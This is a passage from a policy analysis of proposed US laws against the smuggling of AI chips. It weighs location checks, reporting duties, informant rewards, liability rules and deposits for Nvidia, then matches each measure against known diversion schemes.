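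A registry could still have drawn attention to that company. With about 10,000 servers, the company would have been among the largest owners of Nvidia hardware in the region, and an official who sorted the list by size could have asked where it got the electricity to run them.

### Location checks under the Chip Security Act

Bill Foster's original 2025 proposal was stricter than anything now before Congress. Reuters reported that he wanted rules within six months and wanted to keep unlicensed chips from starting. The Chip Security Act, introduced that May, dropped the startup restriction. It would have required location checks and made chipmakers report suspicious transactions and attempted diversion, according to ThePrint's *US lawmakers push for Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed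 the Supermicro indictment, as Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported.

Huizenga's June text requires every covered chip that goes abroad, or changes hands there, to have a "chip security mechanism", which need not be a location check. Commerce could accept any of these:

| Mechanism | Who does the work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site | An inspector | The owner may have time to prepare |
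| Regular statements that all chips are accounted for | An American company that keeps control of them, or another body Commerce trusts | Unavailable to most independent foreign owners |
| Timed signals between the chip and a trusted server | Chipmaker and owner | The chip must be on and connected |
| Another method that gives "significant confidence" | Whoever Commerce decides | Not yet defined |

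A company making these statements must keep continuous control of the chips. The statements would suit a company like Microsoft, which owns and runs its chips abroad, but Supermicro could not use them for servers it had sold.

The bill requires the chip to have the mechanism but does not specify who must provide it. Commerce has to consult the public about which "categories of persons" the requirement should bind. Commerce may not interpret the bill as covering companies that only fabricate chips, such as TSMC, but the requirement could still apply to Nvidia, the server maker, the exporter or the owner. Much of the bill's effect on Nvidia therefore depends on a regulation that has not been written yet.

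If the president signed this version on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to report its proposed mechanisms to Congress by late July 2027, publish draft regulations by late September and finish them by the end of that year. The first rule could use only techniques that were feasible on the day of signing. Commerce would have to complete its first assessment of stronger mechanisms by the end of 2028, and could take another two years to require them. Laiba Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that these periods are far too long for a field that moves as fast as AI. She notes that they are maximums, so Commerce could act sooner.

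The text also has gaps that matter more than its deadlines. It does not direct Commerce to apply the mechanism to chips inside the United States. An American reseller that buys servers at home and smuggles them out is itself the exporter, so the smuggler might be responsible for the check at the border. Nvidia could close this gap voluntarily by putting the same software on every chip it sells, which might be easier than making two versions.

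The bill also would not cover Nvidia's smaller computers, because it applies only to products designed or marketed for data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* cites reports from August 2026 that investigators had found a Jetson Orin, an Nvidia module for robots and other devices, inside a new Russian cruise missile. Russian drones that killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July used the same module. Nvidia replied that it did not sell Jetsons in Russia but that they were available in resale markets.

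Opponents of the tracking requirements have mostly questioned whether they are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. But Nvidia has since announced that it will require monitoring software for some foreign customers, which makes Foster's account easy to believe.

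### Mandatory reports

The original act would have made chipmakers report diversion. Under the June text, Commerce's final rule "may" require someone to tell BIS when a mechanism still can't confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip is where it should be. This duty is weaker because Commerce can leave it out and because it covers only failed checks, whereas much suspicion arises before a chip ships.

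A broader duty would have required sellers to tell BIS about Supermicro's hold on Megaspeed, Nvidia's own block in October 2025 and the refusal of Tommy Shad English's $170 million order. BIS could then have warned other sellers privately.

Reporting a refused order takes a company little work, but reading the reports could take BIS much more. American banks and other financial firms file more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year, partly because they risk punishment for reporting too little but almost never for reporting too much. Chip sellers would probably do the same. But AI servers have far fewer buyers than banks have customers, and Commerce could limit the duty to refused orders above a set value and to sites where many chips have stopped responding.

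Reporting diversion also conflicts with some kinds of liability. If Nvidia had to pay for every diverted chip regardless of its conduct, each report it filed would be evidence against it. A law that combined reporting with this kind of liability would need to cut the penalty steeply for a company that reported a diversion before BIS discovered it.

### Paying informants

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would rely on informants instead of placing requirements on Nvidia as a company. Representatives Tom Kean, a Republican, and Julie Johnson, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in December 2025. According to *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Strengthen AI Chip Export Control Enforcement* (Edwards, 2025), BIS would open a secure portal for tips and reward people whose original, credible information could help it investigate and impose fines. Informants would get confidentiality and protection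 from retaliation. The act is not one of the three measures that Scott cleared for the defence bill.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, runs a similar programme and pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. At those rates, the maximum fine of about $1 billion on the $510 million of servers in the Supermicro case would earn a successful informant $100 million to $300 million, more than almost any sales commission.

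Large smuggling schemes also need many helpers, such as the people who supplied the replica servers or changed the labels on Nvidia's chips. These helpers could find the work strange without being experts in export law. A reward could prompt reports from employees whose own managers were running the scheme. A company's internal checks fail in such cases.

The drawback is that informants get nothing if the government can't collect the fine, because their reward is a percentage of it. A shell company in Malaysia, for example, may have closed by the time BIS fines it. The bill's protection from retaliation would also be hard to enforce for a warehouse worker there. Rewards are therefore best suited to schemes that involve a solvent company, such as a server maker. If no penalty follows, they cost the government little beyond the staff needed to sort real tips from grudges.

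### The case for making the chipmaker pay

Liability makes a company pay for failures but, unlike a duty to take specific steps, lets it decide how to prevent them. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party will then pay for precautions as long as they cost less than the losses they prevent, and officials don't need to know in advance which precautions work.

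Which party can prevent diversion at the lowest cost depends on the kind of diversion. It may be the server maker when the delivery address is false, but the data-centre operator when the tenant is a restricted buyer. On this argument alone, Nvidia should not pay for every kind of diversion.

A better economic reason to start with Nvidia is that it has the bargaining power to shift liability to other companies by contract. If the law made Nvidia pay for diverted chips, Nvidia could demand that Supermicro cover the cost of any diversion through Supermicro's customers, and threaten to send its next chips to Dell if Supermicro refused. Supermicro could make similar demands of resellers. Liability would tend to end up with the companies able to prevent diversion, and Congress would not have to identify them. Starting with resellers would not work, because one like Janford Realtor could never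 pay a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars.

This depends on the penalty being large enough to change Nvidia's decisions, and with Nvidia's profit margins that is not a given.

### Would a $100 million order still be worth taking?

Suppose that Nvidia has a $100 million order and knows that the buyer will divert the chips. The chips cost $30 million to make, so Nvidia earns $70 million. Suppose also that Nvidia is liable for the diversion, that BIS can impose the current maximum of twice the order's value, and that there is a 10% chance it will detect the diversion and do so. The expected cost of taking the order is

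10% × $200 million = $20 million.

Nvidia comes out $50 million ahead on average. In general, a penalty makes a sale unprofitable only if

penalty × chance of paying it > profit from the sale.

If a $100 million order yields a $70 million profit, a $200 million penalty is large enough to outweigh that profit only if the chance of paying it exceeds 35%. At a 10% chance, the penalty would have to exceed $700 million, seven times the order's value, which current law does not allow for a civil violation.

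Different assumptions change the result considerably:

| Change to the example | Profit lost by refusing | Expected penalty | Is refusing the cheaper choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70 million | $20 million | No |
| The chance of a penalty rises to 25% | $70 million | $50 million | No |
| A convicted company also forfeits the $100 million it received | $70 million | $30 million | No |
| An honest buyer will take the same chips at the same price | About zero | $20 million | Yes |
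| The seller is a server maker that earns 10% | $10 million | $20 million | Yes |
| There is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing export privileges worth $50 billion | $70 million | $70 million | Break-even |

The penalty needed to deter Nvidia depends most on whether chips are scarce. While Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, even a modest penalty should deter it. If the AI boom slows and unsold chips pile up, the same penalty becomes far too small. A fixed maximum fine would therefore deter Nvidia less as its need for customers grew.

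The fifth row is a problem for proposals to put the burden on the chipmaker, because a fine based on the order's value is severe for a server maker with a thin margin but mild for Nvidia. Basing the fine on profit would correct this, but BIS would then have to contest Nvidia's accounting of what a chip costs.

Losing export privileges is the only existing penalty that is large relative to Nvidia's business, so even a tiny chance of it matters. But Nvidia knows that BIS is very unlikely to impose it. A narrower sanction would be a more credible threat. BIS could suspend sales to one region for six months, or require a licence for every shipment to a server maker whose machines keep going missing.

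Nvidia would rarely be certain that a buyer is a smuggler, and this doubt makes its incentives worse. If there is a 20% chance that the buyer will divert the chips, and a site visit would expose half of such buyers, the visit gives Nvidia a 10% chance of having to refuse the order. Under these assumptions, the visit saves $2 million in expected penalties but loses $7 million in expected profit, so Nvidia would do better not to visit even if the visit were free. The visit would pay for itself only if Nvidia could sell the chips to someone else. Liability with a weak penalty can therefore leave a seller with a reason not to check its buyers, much as the current knowledge standard does.

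The example leaves out damage to Nvidia's reputation, shareholder lawsuits and executives' fear of prison, which could easily outweigh $50 million for a company of Nvidia's size. It also overstates Nvidia's expected penalty today, which is close to zero when a server maker is the exporter and nobody at Nvidia knows of the diversion.

### Negligence, strict liability or a deposit

Huizenga's text would not change this. It treats a breach of the chip-security rules as a violation of existing export law, with the existing penalties, and creates no new liability for a diversion that happens despite compliance. If Congress wanted a liability standard for such diversions, it would have to choose one.

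Under negligence, Nvidia would pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care. The best-known test comes from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A party is careless if the precaution it skipped would have cost less than the harm multiplied by the chance of that harm. Suppose that one order in 50 is diverted, a $20,000 site visit would prevent half of those diversions, and the harm is worth at least the price of the servers. On a $30 million order, the visit prevents $300,000 of expected harm, so skipping it is careless. On a single $300,000 server, it prevents only $3,000, so Nvidia could reasonably skip it. Skipping the visit becomes careless for orders above about $2 million, or seven servers.

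Congress or BIS could change the definition of knowledge to include what a reasonable company would have found out. Nvidia would then no longer benefit from not asking questions. But the parties would argue in each case over what was reasonable, and BIS would probably publish a list of checks that protect any company that performs them.

Private lawsuits over AI accelerators would be harder to bring, but Nvidia's Jetson modules in Russian weapons might support one, since investigators recovered an identifiable module from a missile. Relatives of someone killed by such a weapon would still have to show that Nvidia owed them a duty and that better screening of resellers would have kept the module out of Russia.

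Strict liability would make Nvidia liable for diversion whether or not it had been careful, which would give it a reason to invent precautions that no regulator had thought of. But Nvidia would pay even when an insider at a server maker had deceived everyone, and it would have a strong reason to keep quiet about any diversion it discovered. The rule also would not raise the 10% chance of detection.

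A forfeitable deposit would address the difficulty of detecting diversion. For each large order, the chipmaker would put money into an account and get it back after, say, two years if the chips were still where they should be. An owner could prove this with a location check or an inspection, and would have to document any chips that had broken. Officials would not need to show that missing chips had gone to China. A $20 million deposit that Nvidia was sure to lose would cost it as much, on average, as a 10% chance of a $200 million fine. The deposit resembles Philip Morris's payments for seized cigarettes, except that forfeiting it would not require a customs seizure.

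Deposits are expensive, however. Nvidia would presumably pass the requirement on to buyers. A 20% deposit on the $30 million order would tie up $6 million for two years, which at 8% interest would cost $960,000, or about 3% of the price. A deposit of that size might not deter smugglers either. One reported deal priced H100s at $50,000 each, compared with about $31,000 per chip in the Supermicro case. If that difference is typical, a smuggler could lose a 20% deposit and still make money. A 60% deposit would take most of the smuggler's profit, but would add nearly 10% to an honest buyer's costs.

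### Objections and replies

Honest buyers would pay for most of these measures, but the fees matter less than the delay. If AI servers lose their value over five years, $30 million of idle equipment loses about $500,000 in value a month, 25 times the assumed price of a site visit. A slow check could harm a small cloud company while barely affecting Amazon, which can vouch for its own machines. The best way to limit the delay is to do the checks while the server maker is still building the order, or to let the machines start running and inspect them before the next shipment. The June text also lets Commerce use lighter mechanisms for countries and companies it considers low-risk.

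Companies and officials worried about foreign competition say that each extra demand on Nvidia's customers helps Huawei. Huang has made this argument about bans on selling to China, where it is strongest. It is weaker for checks on sales to Malaysia, since the buyer can still get the chips. AMD would face the same rules, and Chinese companies cannot yet supply the rest of the world in volume, though that could change within a few years. Khawam notes that the January rule could allow nearly 900,000 H200-class chips into China, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. Huizenga's text provides for an annual review of foreign competitors and a waiver. Before using the waiver, Commerce must find that the mechanisms burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and must send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days ahead.

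Privacy is a more difficult objection. A timed signal reveals little beyond the country or region, but a registry would show an American agency who owns most of the world's advanced computing power and where it is. Foreign governments would dislike that, and hackers would want to steal the data. Commerce could make the registry less detailed and have an auditor hold each site's exact address. The act's text rules out reading it as an order to install kill switches. That should help reassure customers who fear that Washington could turn off their data centres, but it does not stop Commerce from seeking such a power under other laws.

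Rehman worries that companies will comply on paper and change nothing. She points out that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, and an owner who knows the date can prepare. In the Supermicro case, for example, the company's compliance team conducted the kind of inventory that the act would accept, and allegedly counted replicas. A fairly simple remedy is for auditors to pick the date and the machines at random and verify each machine's identity while it is running. Commerce could write this into the regulation, although the June text does not require it to. A liability rule is less open to this problem because it depends on whether the chips went missing, regardless of how good the company's records are.

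The remaining objection is moral. Nvidia did not lie about the end user or repack the servers, and punishing one company for another's crime seems unfair. This is a good argument against large strict-liability fines and against treating every diverted chip as proof of wrongdoing. It has less force against a duty to make enquiries, because the company would then answer for its own failure to ask. A milder form of strict liability would require Nvidia to hand over only its profit on diverted chips. That would involve no finding of guilt, and Nvidia would no longer earn as much from a smuggler's order as from a legitimate one. It would not deter much by itself, because a company that loses its profit only on detected diversions still gains on average.

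### The proposals against the known schemes

Matching the known cases to the measures that might have caught them involves some guesswork. The table assumes that the duties to identify end users and report suspicions would cover sales to American resellers, and that location checks would follow the June text. Most of the schemes are still allegations, and nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted any chips. The table omits fines and deposits because they affect how hard a seller looks and do not catch anyone directly.

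| Scheme | Nvidia must identify the end user | Registry | Duty to report suspicions | Location checks | Rewards for informants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Likely; the named buyer was not at its address | Only if someone checked the entry | Only if Supermicro had doubts | Possible, if ALX had to show that the chips were answering from Singapore | Possible |
| Janford Realtor | Likely; a property company had no use for the chips | Only if someone checked the entry | Likely, if the seller looked at Janford's business | No; Nvidia's software does not support A100s | Possible |
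| Hao Global | Likely; 7,000 chips need a large building | No; the chips were supposedly staying in the US | Only if Lenovo had doubts | No; it was a domestic sale | Likely; workers allegedly changed the labels |
| EarthMade | Likely, with visits to the named users | Possible, once several users proved false | Unlikely; its bank saw the odd payments | Possible, after the first shipments | Possible |
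| Supermicro's pass-through company | Likely, if Nvidia insisted on seeing the servers run | Possible; the company would have been a conspicuously large owner | Unlikely; insiders supplied the answers | Likely; thousands of servers would have been silent | Likely; many people handled the replicas |
| Megaspeed's order through a Japanese company | Possible, if Nvidia asked why the buyer needed 1,000 servers | Possible | Partly; a report of the earlier hold would have put other sellers on guard | Likely, if the servers left Japan | Possible; Sun knew the real buyer |
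| Megaspeed's uncounted chips | Possible, if Nvidia traced the shell company's owner | Likely; it would have exposed the 50,000-chip error | Likely; Nvidia would have had to report the blocked inspection | Likely for installed chips; crated ones cannot answer | Possible |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Nvidia says its checks already stopped them | Not needed | Likely to have warned the next seller | Not needed | Possible |
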